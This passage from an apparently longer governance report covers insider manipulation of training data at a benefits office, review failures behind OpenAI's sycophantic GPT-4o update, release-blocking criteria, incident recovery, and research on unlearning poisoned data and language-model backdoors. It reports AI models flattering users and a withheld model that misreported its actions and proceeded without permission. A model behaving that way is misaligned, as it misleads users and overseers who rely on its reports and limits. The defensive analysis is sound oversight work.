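These provisions only partly cover the manipulation described in earlier sections. The security paragraph begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties", but an investigator who enters a false code is authorised to enter codes. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so a regulator could reasonably apply it to insiders. Like the NIST taxonomy, though, it doesn't clearly cover redefined metrics or hand-picked raters. It is also unclear whether a model that engineers retrain every few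 months "continues to learn" under the feedback-loop provision.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, delayed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 15.

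The technical standards are also late. Developers who follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development.

### A duty to prevent manipulation and a right to check

Article 15 requires developers to protect their systems but gives outsiders no right to check that they did. For benefits systems and most other uses in Annex III, Article 43 lets the developer assess its own compliance without an outside body. Article 72 also makes the developer responsible for monitoring the system after release.

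The authorities that enforce the Act have much stronger powers. Under Article 74 they can obtain a high-risk system's documentation, its training and test data, and in some circumstances its source code. Article 85 lets a claimant complain to these authorities, and Article 86 lets her ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her. Neither right lets her see who labelled the training data or whether anyone changed the labels. The Act also gives journalists and independent researchers no general right of inspection.

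The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year. But the auditors depend on the platform for most of their evidence. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies delayed data they had promised to researchers, supplied data with errors or provided none.

Access also doesn't help if the evidence wasn't kept. An authority that obtains the benefits office's training table in 2028 cannot tell which codes someone changed in 2026 unless the office kept the originals. Until the law requires more, a public body that buys an AI system can put the missing rights in the contract. It could ask to see the label history, the assignment logs and the number of variants the supplier tested, and to let an outside auditor choose the cases after the supplier has finalised its answers.

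## Running a review: order of checks, power to stop, and recovery

A regulator can ask for records and tests, but usually only the organisation that trains a model can hold back a bad version before anyone uses it. OpenAI had that choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. There is no evidence that anyone manipulated the user ratings used to train the update. But a harmful training signal passed a serious review, and a manipulated one could have passed in the same way.

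### How the GPT-4o update passed review

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

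Testing changes one at a time can easily miss their combined effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.6 below a frank one on the primary reward but gains 0.25 over it on each of three new signals. Adding any one signal leaves the flattering answer 0.35 behind, but adding all three puts it 0.15 ahead, so training starts to favour flattery even though every rating is honest.

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the winning version, HH, also made people more likely to come back daily. But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured users' approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings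 that the reward used. A model that had learned to flatter would score well on both the test and the reward.

Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, somewhat differently, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

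The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, released in March, was also flawed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that the company did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

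OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and note the known limitations of each update. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) still listed as open questions who had authorised the release and what threshold it had to meet. OpenAI also had not arranged for outsiders to verify its fixes.

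Later, in September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission, according to Zeff's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is decent evidence that safety findings can now block a launch at OpenAI. It is a weaker test of the promise about expert judgment, because the model had also done badly on formal tests.

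### Who can change the signal, and who can stop a release

Changing the weight of a reward signal can have the same effect as changing thousands of labels, so the benefits office should control both equally strictly. The rule that someone other than the author must approve each edit to the guidance should also cover changes to metrics and reward weights. The approver should not be judged on the figure that the change is likely to raise. The head of appeals would be a good choice, since appeals staff see the decisions that went wrong. An office too small to separate these jobs could borrow an approver from another agency.

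The approver should see the combined model as well as the individual changes. If a release contains five changes, the engineers can also train five versions that each leave one out. This takes five extra training runs but shows which change is responsible if the combined model behaves badly. Like retraining without one supplier's data, it can miss a fault that two changes each cause on their own.

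The office should decide which findings block a release before it sees any results. At a minimum, these should include:

- data, guidance or reward code that does not match the approved version
- a clear fall in accuracy on a sensitive topic, whatever the overall average
- the lack of any test for a behaviour that the office's own rules forbid
- an unresolved objection from an experienced reader

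The last of these is the hardest to apply, because a feeling that something is wrong can't be compared directly with a percentage. An objection could reasonably delay the release for a week while the office turns it into a test. If a reader finds the new memos pushy, colleagues could read 40 pairs of memos, one from each version, without knowing which is which, and pick the pushier memo in each pair. If the versions were equally pushy, the chance of the new one being picked 28 or more times would be less than 1%. At ten minutes a pair, this takes about one working day. If the test finds nothing, the manager may release the model but has to record why they set the objection aside.

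Let D be the benefit lost through a delay, H the harm from releasing a faulty model and p the chance that the model is faulty. If the extra testing is sure to find a fault, delay is worthwhile when

p > D / (D + H)

With a D of €5,000 and an H of €100,000, a 5% chance of a fault is enough. If testing would find a fault only half the time, the threshold rises to about 9%. An objection from someone who objects to every release hardly changes p, so the office should track whose objections turn out to be right.

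### What official guidance leaves to the operator

The most detailed government advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Agencies in eight countries also produced a guide to AI supply chains, available from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The supply chain guide's March 2026 revision added advice on quarantining data, testing performance and revising risk management, according to the change list in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

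| Decision | What the guidance specifies | What the operator must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who may alter training data | NSA: whoever makes a revision signs it, including revisions to RLHF data | Who has permission to make revisions |
| Who may change a metric, weight or scoring rule | No specific rule | Who proposes and who approves |
| When to abort training | NSA: when the database fails its certificate check | Whether a suspicious pattern in valid records is enough |
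| When to allow a new version | NCSC-NZ: after verification, testing and approval | The pass marks, and who has a veto |
| How to handle an incident | NCSC-NZ: maintain a response plan | What the plan contains |

The NSA also recommends a signed, append-only record of every change to the data, and fresh verification whenever user feedback enters the model. This would make it much harder for an engineer to rewrite old labels unnoticed. But a signature shows only who recorded a label and that nobody has changed it since, so a dishonest rater can still sign a false one. The GPT-4o ratings would presumably have passed every such check, because they were real.

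Some of the advice needs adapting for insiders. The NSA suggests that abrupt changes point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift, but at the benefits office a new software default could change the outcome codes overnight, and a dishonest rater could work slowly for a year. The NSA also advises that "suspicious data should not be stored". This makes sense when an organisation is about to accept a dataset from outside, but an investigator needs to keep suspicious labels as evidence. The newer guide's quarantine is a better model, with the data on an isolated system that no training program can read.

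### From an alarm to a repaired model

Suppose the office retrains its reward model every quarter. After each retraining, trusted judges compare 60 new pairs of memos on each of 20 topics, and the reward model's choices normally match theirs on 80% of pairs. In October they match on only 37 of the 60 pairs about shared addresses. The table gives rough times for the resulting review, assuming five minutes per judgment and a few hours to train a reward model.

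| Step | Time and cost | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 100 hours of judging each quarter | About five hours to re-check 60 pairs |
| Freeze | Less than an hour | A delayed update; staff write some memos themselves |
| Preserve records | Half a day, plus storage | More copies of claimants' data to protect |
| Trace the source | Two to five days; about 20 training runs | An honest rater under suspicion |
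| Remove and re-label | About 10 hours for 40 labels, with three judges each | Very little, since the new labels are still useful |
| Retrain | Several days to two weeks | Wasted computing; perhaps some lost improvements |
| Prove the effect is gone | About 20 hours of judging | The same |

The office must choose how sensitive to make the alarm. If it investigates whenever agreement falls to 40 out of 60 or lower, it gets a little under one false alarm a year across all topics and catches a real fall to 60% almost nine times in ten. A limit of 38 reduces false alarms to about one every six years but catches the same fall only about three quarters of the time. The lower limit makes sense only if investigations take a lot of work, and the quickest check takes minutes. Engineers run the previous quarter's model on the same 60 pairs. If it also does badly, the claims or the judges have probably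 changed. In this example it agrees on 47, so the fault is probably in the new model.

**Freeze.** The office stops all retraining so that suspect labels cannot enter another model. This doesn't help claimants whose memos come from the model already in use, so the office should also switch off automatic memos about shared addresses at once, a stopgap like OpenAI's quick prompt change, and then restore an earlier model. Benefit payments continue as normal.

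Before telling the raters about the problem, someone outside the engineering team copies the labels, assignment logs, guidance versions, reward code, training settings, access logs and every saved model to storage that nobody can overwrite. Announcing the investigation first would give the culprit time to edit the logs.

To trace the source of a fault, investigators start with the checks that are quickest and require no accusation. They look for edits to the guidance or reward code, then for unusual assignments, and only then compare individual raters. Suppose the training set has 100 labels that compare a cautious memo with a firm one on shared addresses, and the office assigned the pairs at random. One account supplied 40 of the labels and chose the firm memo 39 times, while everyone else chose the cautious memo in 48 of 60 pairs. The retraining comparison used to test a suspect supplier's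 data can also show whether these labels caused the fault, but not whether the rater was dishonest. The office can pause the account and repair the model while it hears the rater's explanation.

**Removal and re-labeling.** If the rater had judged like everyone else, the cautious memo would have won 32 of the 40 pairs instead of one, so about 31 labels are probably false. Deleting only those 31 would understate the cautious memo's reward lead, because it removes pairs that memo should have won but keeps all the firm memo's honest wins. The cautious memo would have 49 wins to 20, a lead of ln(49/20), or 0.90, whereas honest labels would give ln(80/20), or 1.39. Deleting all 40 of the rater's labels leaves 48 wins to 12, which also gives 1.39. Getting new labels for all 40 pairs should give about the same result without shrinking the dataset.

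**Retraining.** Deleting the suspect labels does not repair a model already trained on them. Training has turned them into small changes across many weights, and the model does not use the label table when it runs. The damage may also have spread. The memo writer was trained with the reward model, and its firmer memos led to more fraud interviews, which produced outcome codes for the predictive model. The office therefore has to list everything it made from the suspect labels and rebuild it in order, starting with the reward model.

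Recovery should start from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from before the first suspect label. If the account opened in February, the April and July models are both suspect even though they passed their tests, and the office has to go back to January. OpenAI's rollback shows why the most recent version is tempting but can be a bad choice. Going back further loses more real improvements at first, but retraining on the cleaned data should restore most of them. A register of approved versions, which NCSC-NZ recommends, makes the right checkpoint easier to find.

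Showing that a fault is gone takes more evidence than raising an alarm. If the repaired model agrees with the judges on 48 of 60 new pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 246 pairs. The pairs have to be new because the investigators may have adjusted the repair to fit the old ones. The office should also train the repaired model several times with different random seeds, in case one good result was luck. It should reopen the cases of claimants who had a fraud interview because of a bad memo.

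### Unlearning as a cheaper repair

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. A model that has stopped giving the bad answer may not qualify. They cite work in which a little further training, or storing the model's weights less precisely, brought back supposedly forgotten material.

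Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods. None worked as well as retraining across the different attacks, even though each received every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the original training compute. In one attack on an image classifier, poisoning had cut accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% for retraining. The same method typically failed against attacks that changed the model's answers only on chosen inputs. A standard privacy test also wrongly indicated that most methods had erased the data.

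Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, supported by experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so reversing the change takes more steps. They also move it in a direction that clean data barely affects. At the benefits office, training on thousands of good memos about late paperwork might do little to correct a preference about shared addresses.

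Results from June 2026 fit the second explanation. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors in six language models and then trained them on clean text for 20 steps, about 84 million tokens (words or parts of words). The backdoors survived this training, but 20 steps on text in which 1% of samples contained a backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation largely removed that backdoor. This sometimes removed other backdoors too, though those that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The method also requires the defender to know at least one trigger.

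*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. In models that summarise documents, the researchers used influence functions to find suspicious training examples, then reversed the training steps for those examples. This restored on average 85% of the original behaviour, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, it restored 78% to 82%. Restoring 85% of a model's behaviour still leaves some of the damage, so these results don't really contradict the earlier failures. The remaining damage could be acceptable if it affects a summary's tone, but not if it affects advice that leads to fraud interviews.

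Retraining works only if the office has found nearly all the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the effects even when the defenders had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the remaining examples put the trigger back into the new model. By contrast, an unlearning method called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parts of a network that matter most for the bad examples, removed one standard backdoor when the defenders knew only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But success against one kind of backdoor may not carry over to others, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes attackers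 who reactivate what is left of a backdoor after a repair.

There is less evidence on flipped labels. *MUBox* (2025) tested them on image classifiers, and results varied widely by method. One method could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. For preference data, *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes reversing the influence of selected labels on the reward model and then fine-tuning the language model. This approach is meant to correct bad answers rather than to undo an attack.

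For the benefits office, retraining the reward model takes only a few hours, so unlearning would save little time. The memo writer takes longer to retrain, so unlearning could be a reasonable temporary repair if staff check every memo on the affected topic. Once the retrained version is ready, the office can compare the two on the same claims to see whether unlearning is reliable enough to use next time.
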